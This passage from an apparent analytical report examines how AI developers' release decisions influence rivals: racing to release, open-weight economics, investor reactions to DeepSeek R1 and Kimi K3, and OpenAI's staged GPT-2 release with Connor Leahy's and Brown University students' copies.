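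This experiment is weak evidence about how companies behave. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, with no customers, regulators or reputation to consider. They could see whether their opponent had played Safe, whereas an AI company usually cannot tell how thoroughly a competitor has tested. A setback hurt only the player. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. It does give modest support to the idea behind the middle range of the game, that people respond to what the other side does, even when the stated risk makes little difference to them.

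### Forecasts made before GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of the release. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks published with the launch, has a short section on "acceleration risk". This meant the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI development as a whole. OpenAI gave this concern as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

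OpenAI recruited people with a record in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months or running a quieter publicity campaign than the one for GPT-3 would reduce acceleration.

These forecasts address how much a release changes the probability that others act, which is the hardest term in the accounting rule to estimate. Developers rarely attempt this, and OpenAI called its approach experimental. But OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, the questions, the indicators or the size of the predicted effects, so a reader cannot tell whether the forecasters expected six months of delay to remove half of the acceleration or a fiftieth of it. The forecasters had good records but no special access to the plans of Google or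 anyone else. Nobody can now check their answer, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the further delay.

OpenAI cautioned, based on recent releases, that keeping quiet about a model may achieve little, particularly when the model has new abilities that people can easily access. It named no examples but was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had presented a few months earlier as a "research preview" and which users then publicized themselves.

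OpenAI concluded from a separate evaluation that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competitors' products. This is slower than a rival hurrying its launch, because a company has to see the demand and then build a product to meet it.

### ChatGPT and Google's answer

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google, which had invented much of the underlying technology, declared a "code red". In February 2023 it announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained a factual error.

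Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). He said the product still had many problems when ChatGPT came out and was not yet at a level people would have accepted from Google.

Companies rarely say this much about what they would otherwise have done, but Pichai's remark leaves the size of the effect unclear. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, ChatGPT brought Google's release forward by about that long. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google had already been planning to launch at roughly the time it did, and ChatGPT may have changed the date very little. He was also speaking nearly three years later, as the head of Google, explaining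 why a smaller company had launched first.

If ChatGPT did hurry Google, it could have done so in two ways. The first is the pressure in the game, because waiting meant coming second once a rival was on the market. The second is that Google learned something about c. It had feared that the public would not tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, then saw millions of people happily use one. The difference matters to a developer considering holding back, because if ChatGPT had disappeared, Google would no longer have felt the pressure but would still have known that people put up with the errors.

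### Gemini 3, the "code red" and GPT-5.2

Three years later, OpenAI was the one reacting to Google. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo to staff and said he was moving resources to ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the company's new model was a direct response to Gemini 3. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports her saying that OpenAI had been building the model for "many months". Other executives said that selected customers had been testing it for "several weeks", from which Kahn infers that it was complete before the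 code red.

Most of this evidence concerns when OpenAI built the model, but the question is when it decided to launch. A company can spend many months building a model and still bring the launch forward by two weeks. Altman's memo is better evidence about the date because, according to Goldman, he already promised staff in it that a new reasoning model would come the following week. So if Gemini 3 changed the date, OpenAI had probably made the change by 1 December, within 13 days of Google's release. The code red could then have been a result of the same alarm over Gemini 3 rather than the cause of the launch. In that case Simo's denial would be true, but Google's release could still have brought GPT-5.2 forward.

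OpenAI did delay its advertising business and several other projects to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT, and Simo confirmed the shift in resources. Neither side disputes this indirect effect of Gemini 3, although it concerns what OpenAI worked on rather than how soon it released a model.

These accounts do not show that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less than it had intended. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures. Any company would say this, but an earlier date does not prove her wrong, because a developer can save time without testing less, for example by dropping a feature or working through a holiday.

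### Telling cause from sequence

When companies release models this often, one launch will regularly follow soon after another by chance. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3. If a company released a notable model every six weeks regardless of what its rivals did, a rival's launch on a random date would still have a 55% chance (23 days out of 42) of being followed by the company's next release within 23 days.

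The best evidence that one release brought forward another would be the second company's own dated plans. If OpenAI's schedule of 17 November gave a January release date and its schedule of 25 November gave 11 December, Gemini 3 would be the likely reason for the change. Test plans from the same dates would show whether the company had dropped or shortened any checks, which matters more for safety than the launch date does. Courts and regulators can sometimes obtain such documents.

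A researcher could compare many releases to see whether companies release models sooner than usual after a rival's launch. The study would have to focus on surprise launches, because rivals may respond to an expected launch before it happens. A shared cause could also mislead the researcher. If new chips reached several companies in the same season, those companies would release models close together even if none of them was watching the others.

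Delays with an outside cause would better test whether one developer's release brings forward another's. When the US government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, the timing did not depend on how close its rivals were to launching. If rivals had delayed their launches during the 19 days before Anthropic restored access, that would suggest they had been hurrying because of Anthropic. One such episode would prove little, since the models had already been released and everyone could expect them to return.

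### Catching up on a leaderboard

LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, has records of a larger set of releases. It uses the votes to rate each model, and a model's rating rises as it wins comparisons. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

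One study examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new flagship, meaning a different model became its highest-rated. For each category, the study measured how far the old flagship had trailed the best rival and how much the new flagship improved on the old. Developers improved more where they had been further behind. The coefficient was 0.48 (standard error about 0.12), so a gap 10 points larger went with an extra improvement of 4.8 points. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

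Some of this could be due to chance, because if an old model's rating happens to be too low, both its gap and the improvement that follows look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this. They also used a separate set of votes to estimate the coefficient that chance alone would produce, which was about 0.10, far below 0.48.

A developer can trail in coding either because its own model is poor at it or because a rival's is excellent, so the 0.48 does not necessarily measure competitive pressure. When Raman and colleagues separated the two, the developer's own weakness mattered, but a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. The coefficient for the rival's rating was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even without competitors, a developer might improve most where it is weakest, because easy improvements remain there.

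The study measures how capable models are, not whether developers rushed to release them. The coefficient would be the same whether a developer closed half of a gap in four months or fourteen, and whether it tested thoroughly or skipped its tests. A rushed model might even show less catching up, since its developer had less time to improve it.

The study also found that the gap in rating between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and that the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. Askell and colleagues expected close competition to make racing worse, because a developer just behind the leader can hope to get ahead by cutting corners, and the leader knows this. In terms of the game, more developers are now close enough to tie by releasing quickly.

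Customers, though, seem to be dividing their business among more developers. Raman and colleagues also examined OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. They calculated an "effective number" of developers, which counts a company for less if it has only a small share of the use. This number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. A company that comes second can evidently still find customers there, so second place may be worth more than the 3 that the game gives it, and the pressure to match a rival's launch may be weaker. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily. Coming second may be a bigger disadvantage among ordinary ChatGPT users, who have less reason to try something else.

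## How open weights change what rivals build and publish

In the previous section's game, every developer wants to sell its model. Some real developers publish the weights instead, so their rivals have to compete with a model that anyone can download for free.

### Why a company gives away an expensive model

Most explanations of why companies release open models come from older research on open-source software, which *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews. The most common is that free software brings in customers for something else the company sells. NVIDIA, for example, sells AI chips and publishes a family of open models called Nemotron. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges companies for running them on its cloud. A company may also hope that its design will become the standard, that developers will build products on it, or that outsiders will improve it. Companies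 that depend on a powerful supplier sometimes back a free alternative to reduce that dependence.

Habibi quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that he wanted to build generative AI "into every single one of our products". Zuckerberg did not expect Llama, Meta's family of open models, to earn much in the near term.

Giving a model away can also weaken a rival. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by publishing a model, while a company that sells access to a similar model may have to cut its prices. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, states the general principle that a firm that controls distribution, infrastructure or the customer relationship benefits when the products that complement it become cheap.

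Companies also like the good reputation that openness brings. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, reports that critics call some claims of openness "open washing", because many firms call a model open source without granting all the freedoms the term implies, which are to use, study, modify and share the model.

### What rivals lose and gain

The most immediate effect is on price. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, its comparable reasoning model. DeepSeek could not have raised its price far, because anyone with rented chips could run the same weights and charge less.

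Open weights also give rivals a model to build on. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen.

Habibi tried to measure whether access to weights produces new research or just replaces older models in existing projects. Meta made its first LLaMA model available to researchers in February 2023, under a non-commercial licence. Habibi compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of about 4,800 people who worked on software unrelated to AI. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and period. The increase in work on public projects came mainly from academics.

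OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, but Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, when looking only at the days before GPT-4. A bigger problem is that language-model research was growing quickly at the time, and Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA. GitHub activity also measures effort rather than results. The study makes it plausible that open weights speed up other people's research, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

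### When opening a model pays

Habibi also looked at which models developers open, using 86 models with scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. For every 10 points a model scored above the best existing open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Companies were less likely than non-profit developers to open models, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies.

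Habibi explains this pattern with a formal model of one firm. The firm owns a share of all the software products that could use a language model, and its own language model is better than the best open one. In each period it makes a choice:

- If it opens its model, outsiders' work improves the model and the firm's own products earn more. It can no longer sell access, and it cannot reverse the decision.
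- If it keeps the model closed, it sells access to outsiders, but only its own work improves the model. Outsiders who don't pay use the open rival and improve that instead.

A firm with a small lead opens its model, because outsiders would pay little for something only slightly better than the free alternative. Above a certain lead, selling access is worth more. A small firm also prefers to sell access, because it has few products that would benefit from outsiders' improvements. A very large firm does so much of the work itself that outsiders add little. Mid-sized firms have the most reason to open their models, and Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies count as mid-sized in this sense, because language models have so many uses.

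A firm that stays closed charges less than its most profitable short-run price, because every customer it drives away helps improve the open rival. A firm with a large lead also gains if the open-source community becomes less productive, which would give it a selfish reason to lobby for limits on open models.

Each open release raises the standard that the next model has to beat. Habibi's estimate is a correlation across 86 models, and developers that keep their models closed differ in many other ways from those that don't. If the estimate were causal, an open release that raised the best open score by 5 points would make a rival about 5 percentage points more likely to open a model it had already built. Three such rivals would add 0.15 open releases on average. The theory also predicts that good free models discourage smaller firms from training their own, so an open release could leave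 fewer developers, with a larger share of them publishing weights.

Whether a firm opens its model depends heavily on how much outsiders improve it. In Habibi's baseline, outsiders' work is as productive as the firm's own. If their work is much less productive, the firm never opens its model, even when its lead is tiny.

### A later entrant and the firms that adapt models

Xu and colleagues study a different situation, in which a paid competitor arrives later. An incumbent sells a model in the first period. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, pays a fee for each use and spends effort adapting the model for its customers. In the second period an entrant offers another model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between them.

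The incumbent sets its fee and its degree of openness, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights. Openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, but the deployer can reuse some of the same public tools to adapt the entrant's model. Experience works the other way, because what the deployer learns from using one model does not carry over to the other. The deployer stays with the incumbent if

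**k × Q ≥ η**

where Q is the deployer's effort in the first period, k is how much that experience lowers its later costs, and η is the incumbent's openness in the first period.

Putting the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations into its formulas gives these results:

| Value of experience (k) | Incumbent's best strategy | First fee | Openness, as a share of the maximum | Who serves the deployer later | Incumbent's total profit |
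|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 100% | Entrant | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 22% | Incumbent | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 86% | Incumbent | 9.0 |

When experience is worth little, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by being very closed, so it does better to open the model fully, charge a high fee while it can, and let the deployer leave. When experience is worth more, the incumbent makes the model more closed to keep the deployer. When experience is worth more still, a low fee encourages so much use that the deployer stays even though the model is fairly open. The incumbent therefore helps a later entrant most in the first case, when it doesn't try to keep the deployer.

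The high fee in "Harvest" would be hard to sustain with open weights. The theory assumes that the incumbent controls the price of using its model, but once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and charge less. The strategy makes more sense for a company that publishes its tools and documentation but keeps the weights private.

Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire. With k = 0.25, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer under such a law, so it raises its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort in the first period falls from 5.1 to 3.1, even though the model is easier to adapt. Its effort in the second period rises from 12.9 to 14.1, because the law makes the entrant's model easier to adapt too. They call it an "openness trap" when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain. With these numbers, that happens only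 when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the range the theory covers. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model. The theory also assumes that the two models are equally capable, which removes one of the main reasons for switching.

### A legal threshold for "open"

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the developer makes money from them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this kind of rule affects what a developer publishes. In the paper's theory, one company builds a general model and another, the specialist, adapts it. A regulator sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for models that fall short of it.

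If the developer complies, it opens its model exactly as far as the threshold and no further. It prefers to stay closed and pay the penalty when

**p < θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]**

Here α₀ is the model's performance at release, which also determines the cost of preparing it for open release, and α₁ is its performance after the specialist has improved it. δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is its gain in reputation from openness, and c is the cost of hosting. The right-hand side is what the developer would lose by releasing the model openly. This loss is usually larger for a better model, so a penalty large enough to make the developer of a weak model open it may be too small to have the same effect for a strong one. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the developer withdraws its model.

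Qiu and colleagues find rules that leave both the developer and the specialist better off when the model is weak. When the model is strong, a rule can at most move income from the developer to the specialist, and a badly chosen rule costs the developer money without making anything more open. The theory leaves out rival developers and harm from misuse, so it is little help in judging whether one company's compliance would push others to comply, though they mention that possibility.

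### A break-even sum

Free models also affect whether an expensive model is worth training. Suppose, hypothetically, that training costs $500 million and that a twelve-month lead over the best open model earns $700 million after running costs, spread evenly over the year. The developer earns about $58 million a month and recovers its training costs after about 8.6 months (500 ÷ 700 × 12). If an equally good open model arrives before then and takes every customer, the developer loses money. If it arrives after four months, the lag that Epoch AI estimated for 2026, the developer earns $233 million, which leaves a net loss of $267 million.

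A developer facing this sum might train a cheaper model, train none, or rush its release. If the open model will arrive on a fixed date, each month of testing shortens the lead by a month and costs $58 million. But if imitators can start work only once the closed model is out, testing delays their model too and the lead stays the same length. Open competition therefore adds most to the pressure to shorten testing when open developers work independently of the closed model.

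The calculation assumes all the customers leave at once. If the open model arrives after four months and the developer keeps 57% of its monthly income for the rest of the year, the developer breaks even. The argument that open models make closed ones a bad investment therefore depends on how many customers leave.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors had to make a similar judgement when DeepSeek released R1 and when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, measured how closing prices changed over the few days around each release.

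| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but different companies suffered. DeepSeek had reported that training the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Investors took this as a sign that AI would need fewer chips. Analysts later doubted DeepSeek's figures, and demand for chips did not fall. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between early 2025 and early 2026, as cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

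Moonshot made no such claim about K3 and charged $3 and $15 per million tokens. K3 uses many tokens to reach an answer. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was about half as fast. Taboga concludes that investors saw K3 as one more good supplier at the existing price. That was worst for companies selling similar models, such as Zhipu, which had made the highest-scoring open model until K3 appeared. Shares in Alibaba, which has many other businesses, barely moved.

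More broadly, Taboga argues that open models mostly shift profits from companies that only make models to those that also own the computing, the products or the customers, rather than wiping out the industry's profits.

The price changes are weak evidence for this. Taboga doesn't try to separate the effect of either release from other news. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip shares and the war between the US and Iran had escalated again. The K3 figures also can't isolate the effect of open weights, because Moonshot had scheduled the weights for publication but not yet released them when it launched the model. A closed model of the same quality and price might have hurt Zhipu just as much.

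### Why closed developers keep investing

Customers usually buy a working service, and the weights are only one part of it. Someone also has to supply the chips to run the model, connect it to other software and company data, keep it running and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Banks and hospitals want a supplier they can hold to a contract. Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity within days of launching K3 and had to stop taking new subscriptions.

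Moving to another model also takes work, because a company has to rebuild its connections, instructions and tests. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of the traffic. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

That loyalty has since weakened. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's traffic when R1 came out, but only 23% by July 2026. The number of tokens they handled still grew almost fortyfold over that period, because total use grew even faster. Such growth could keep a closed developer profitable while it loses market share, though token counts don't measure revenue.

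A closed developer can also win customers back with a better model. K3 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined index of tests. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the index. Some commentators think US laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Taboga notes that the order of events fits this idea but that no public evidence confirms it.

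Opus 5 must already have existed in some form when K3 came out. It may have been finished and held back, or in its last weeks of testing with a launch date already set. Holding back a finished model makes commercial sense only if the company's current model still sells well, since otherwise the company gives up income every month it waits. If laboratories do hold finished models in reserve, an open release could lead a rival to launch its next model weeks earlier without training it any faster.

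### What US developers opened in response

After R1, several US companies published open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a licence that allows commercial use, and Google has its Gemma family. These models can run on modest hardware, and both companies kept their best models closed. Taboga compares this with Microsoft, which once fought the free operating system Linux and now supports it on its cloud. A company that supplies the free version itself can still earn money from the services around it.

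Meta has changed course twice on releasing weights. It published Llama's weights until Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, and said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model.

Zuckerberg gave political reasons for the change. He argued that a few companies should not control the most powerful AI, and that open models give more people access to it (Mint, *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*). Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* quotes him objecting to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". He also wanted US companies to compete better with Chinese open models, and asked the government to loosen restrictions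 on training data (The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). The announcement was partly lobbying, so it is weak evidence of how much each reason mattered.

Meta's decision also fits Habibi's theory. Meta has many products that could use a better model, and Chinese open models were close to the best US ones, so Meta had little lead it could charge for. K3 appeared between the closed launch in April and the announcement in August and may have shrunk that lead further, but this is a guess based on the order of events.

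### Speed among the developers who adapt open models

An open release also starts a smaller race among people who adapt the model. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, examined 66,935 models on Hugging Face derived from 805 open models published in 2024. They measured recognition by users' "likes".

Among derived models with the same number of downloads, those that came out later had fewer likes, by an estimated 10% or so for each 100 days after the original model's release. When twice as many models derived from the same original came out in the same week, each had about 4% to 5% fewer likes.

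The way the researchers counted likes may explain some or all of the penalty for lateness. They had only the total number of likes on 3 February 2026. For a model released on 1 June 2024, a derived version published that day had about 610 days to collect likes, while one published a year later had about 250. Comparing models with equal downloads removes some of this advantage, but downloads also build up over time, and an early release may itself attract more of them.

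Likes are also a weak measure of quality. A popular model may be useful, or it may simply have been the first that people saw, and people can like a model without testing its safety. Liu and colleagues borrowed their approach from research on structural biology, which used objective measures of quality and found that scientists in competitive fields finished projects faster and did worse work. Showing the same thing for open models would require testing whether the versions that came out first were less accurate or less safe than those that took longer.

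## How the expectation of a release changes behaviour beforehand

An investor who sold a competitor's shares because Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3 was acting on an expectation. Developers also choose what to train, how long to test and what to publish based partly on how willing they think a rival is to release a model, and that expectation can change before anything comes out.

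### An announcement in the two-developer game

In the game with two developers, c is a developer's expected loss from releasing untested, and r is A's estimate of the chance that B will release now. A does better to release untested when

**r > (c − 2)/3**

With c = 3.5, the threshold is 0.5. If A puts the chance of a release by B at 40%, it expects 6.0 from testing and 5.7 from releasing, so it tests. Then B announces that a launch is close, and A raises its estimate to 60%. A now expects 5.0 from testing and 5.3 from releasing, so it releases, although B has released nothing and may not have a finished model.

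The announcement can also lead to the launch itself, even if B was bluffing. Once B sees that A is going to release, B has more reason to release too. Both then earn 4.5 instead of the 8 they would have earned by testing.

A rise from 10% to 30% would have changed nothing, because both figures are below the threshold. If c were below 2 or above 5, no announcement would change the choice. Outsiders rarely know a single rival's c, but they can consider a group of rivals whose values of c are assumed to be spread evenly between 2 and 5. Their thresholds are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a rise in r from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the choice of one rival in five. Under the accounting rule, each rival's probability of acting changes by 0.2.

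B's reputation for releasing models influences A as an announcement would, even when B has announced nothing. A estimates r as the chance that B has a model ready multiplied by the chance that B releases a model once it has one. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's model is ready. If B is known for releasing whatever it builds, r is 0.6 and A hurries, but if B is known for holding back half of its models, r is 0.3 and A tests.

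If a company has a reputation for releasing capable models, its rivals have already adjusted to its next launch, so the launch itself may change little. A researcher who compared rivals' behaviour just before and just after the launch would miss most of the effect, because it comes from the reputation.

The same reputation can slow rivals down if they expect a release they can build on. Suppose B publishes its model's weights, and a developer that waits can use them to earn 3 + g instead of 3. The threshold becomes (c − 2)/(3 − g). With c = 3.5 and g = 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so A now tests even if it thinks a release is 60% likely. With the same c and g above 1.5, A tests whatever it expects B to do.

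### Copiers, misusers, defenders and the laboratory itself

Someone who wants a copy of a model can build one or wait for the developer to release the original. Waiting takes no work, so an expected release makes copying less attractive. In 2019 Hugging Face, which then made conversational software, trained its own version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and kept the large version private. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports two reasons given by an employee: publishing would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed, and OpenAI would probably release the model soon anyway.

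Misusers can make the same calculation. A gang that would need six months and $50,000 to build a text generator has no reason to start if it expects a free one in three months. If the developer then cancels the release, the gang has lost three months. A developer could not keep delaying misusers this way for long, because people would stop believing its announcements. This effect is a plausible guess, since there is little public evidence on whether criminals plan around release dates.

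Warning of a release helps defenders, especially if they also get material to work with. In May 2019 OpenAI published about 250,000 samples of text from each version of GPT-2, including the unreleased ones, so that researchers could try to detect machine-written text. By August, OpenAI reported that automatic detectors were right only about 90% to 95% of the time, while a usable system probably needed 99.9% or more. On a million articles written by people, a 5% error rate means 50,000 false accusations, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%. After six months of warning, defenders knew roughly how much detectors had to improve but had not yet made that improvement.

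The laboratory that made the discovery also considers how likely others are to use its method to copy the model. Connor Leahy, a student who tried to reproduce GPT-2, told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need". Suppose sharing a method brings other researchers 2 units of benefit, but 5 units of harm follow if somebody uses it to copy the model and publish the copy. The laboratory should share the method only if it thinks the chance of such a copy is below 40%. Each time someone copies and publishes a withheld model, the laboratory raises its estimate of that chance and becomes more likely to keep its next method private.

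### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 8 million web pages, and could write a page or more of coherent prose, usually after a few attempts. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but would withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam.

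OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model "an experiment" and was not sure it was right. It hoped to start a discussion about when AI researchers should hold work back, as biologists and computer-security researchers already did. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give people time to talk.

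In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release. It published the next size up, gave selected partners the two largest versions, and listed the factors that would decide the later stages. One was how likely others were to reproduce and publish the model, and when, so OpenAI was monitoring would-be copiers who were also following its releases.

| 2019 | Who | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters |
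| May | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 355 million |
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Small versions of Grover, a similar model for writing fake news, with its training code |
| June | Connor Leahy | Plans to publish a copy of the full GPT-2, which he then dropped |
| 20 August | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 774 million |
| 22 August | Two Brown University students | A copy of the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion |
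| September | Salesforce | CTRL, a similar model with 1.6 billion |
| September | The Grover team | The largest Grover |
| 5 November | OpenAI | The full GPT-2 |

On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a full-size version, but someone did two days later.

### Leahy's copy and the argument from precedent

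Leahy was an undergraduate in Germany who thought of himself as a hacker and distrusted authority. He attributed OpenAI's decision to corporate greed. The secrecy also attracted him because, as he told Shevlane, making something off limits makes it more enticing. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind.

He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him through a programme for researchers. At one point he gave up because the machines he had borrowed did not have enough memory. When Google's staff asked for feedback, he mentioned what he was trying to build, and they offered him a much larger system.

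Leahy guessed that somebody at Google found the project funny. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, who also used free Google computing, gave a commercial explanation. Code for a large model has to suit particular chips, and for a time it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on Google's chips than on NVIDIA's. Every published copy promoted Google's chips, and anyone who built on it would find it easiest to keep using them. So Google had a commercial reason to help people reproduce a model that OpenAI was withholding.

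Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and two or so of the researchers behind GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy thought the model was more dangerous than he had believed, but he still meant to publish it.

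He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build very capable AI safely. Shlegeris thought that publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but he worried about the more powerful systems that would follow. Their developers would need time to make them safe, and would be less likely to take it if the field expected everyone to publish immediately. OpenAI had taken a step towards accepting delay as normal, and he thought that step was worth protecting even if GPT-2 was harmless.

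This changed Leahy's mind completely. He did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm. He told Shevlane that the custom at the time was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem.

By then his copy had also proved to be poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy compared the two models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). GPT-2 scored about 19, 9 and 37 on three standard tests, and his copy scored 44, 109 and 202. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February. He still kept it private, because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would have undermined his message.

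### How much one precedent can change

Observers learn something about a whole field from what one person does. Suppose an observer thinks a field is equally likely to be cautious, with 20% of people who have a working copy of a withheld model publishing it, or careless, with 80% doing so. The observer then estimates a 50% chance that the next person with a copy will publish it. After seeing one person publish, the observer should think it 80% likely that the field is careless, and the estimate rises to 68%. After seeing one person hold back instead, it falls to 32%. In the game with c = 3.5, the threshold lies between these two estimates.

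An early case matters much more than a later one. If the observer is already 95% sure that the field is careless, one more publication raises the estimate only from 77% to about 79%. Leahy had a good reason to care about being first that the twentieth person to copy a model would not have had.

Leahy's copy was weak, which supports the objection that his restraint was merely symbolic, because holding back a useless model is easy. If 90% of people in a cautious field would do so, and 80% in a careless one, then seeing it happen lowers the estimate only from 50% to about 48%. People who followed the story could learn more than that from Leahy's restraint, since he had been ready to publish when he thought the copy was good and had changed his mind in public. But he turned out to have given up little, so his decision alone could not show what people with good copies would do.

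The argument from precedent was enough in his case because publishing a bad copy would have helped almost nobody, so even a small chance of protecting a useful norm justified withholding it. A researcher with a good and mostly harmless model would give up much more by withholding it, and the argument doesn't show that the norm is worth that loss. The argument also needs a limit, because otherwise it would justify withholding every model.

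### The Brown University copy

The two Brown students, Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, wanted to show that GPT-2 was so easy to copy that delaying its release would protect no one. To copy it, they reused much of the code that the Grover team had published in May. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stressed in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had copied the model. They argued that many others could do the same, so attackers would get such models anyway, while defenders needed one to build detectors.

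They estimated the cost of training at about $50,000, but their whole project used about $500,000 worth of free Google computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of this was wasted, because they trained ten models and the first was the best. He thought a patient person could train one for less than $10,000. Copying GPT-2 could therefore cost anywhere from $10,000 to $500,000, depending on a person's knowledge and patience, or nothing if a sponsor covered it.

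Google's team had asked the Brown students to release the model quietly. The students did not tell OpenAI's policy staff about their plans, although they had written to some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no answer. Leahy changed his mind after two conversations, but nobody had such a conversation with the students before they published. Talking to them might not have changed their minds, since they had thought about the matter and disagreed with OpenAI.

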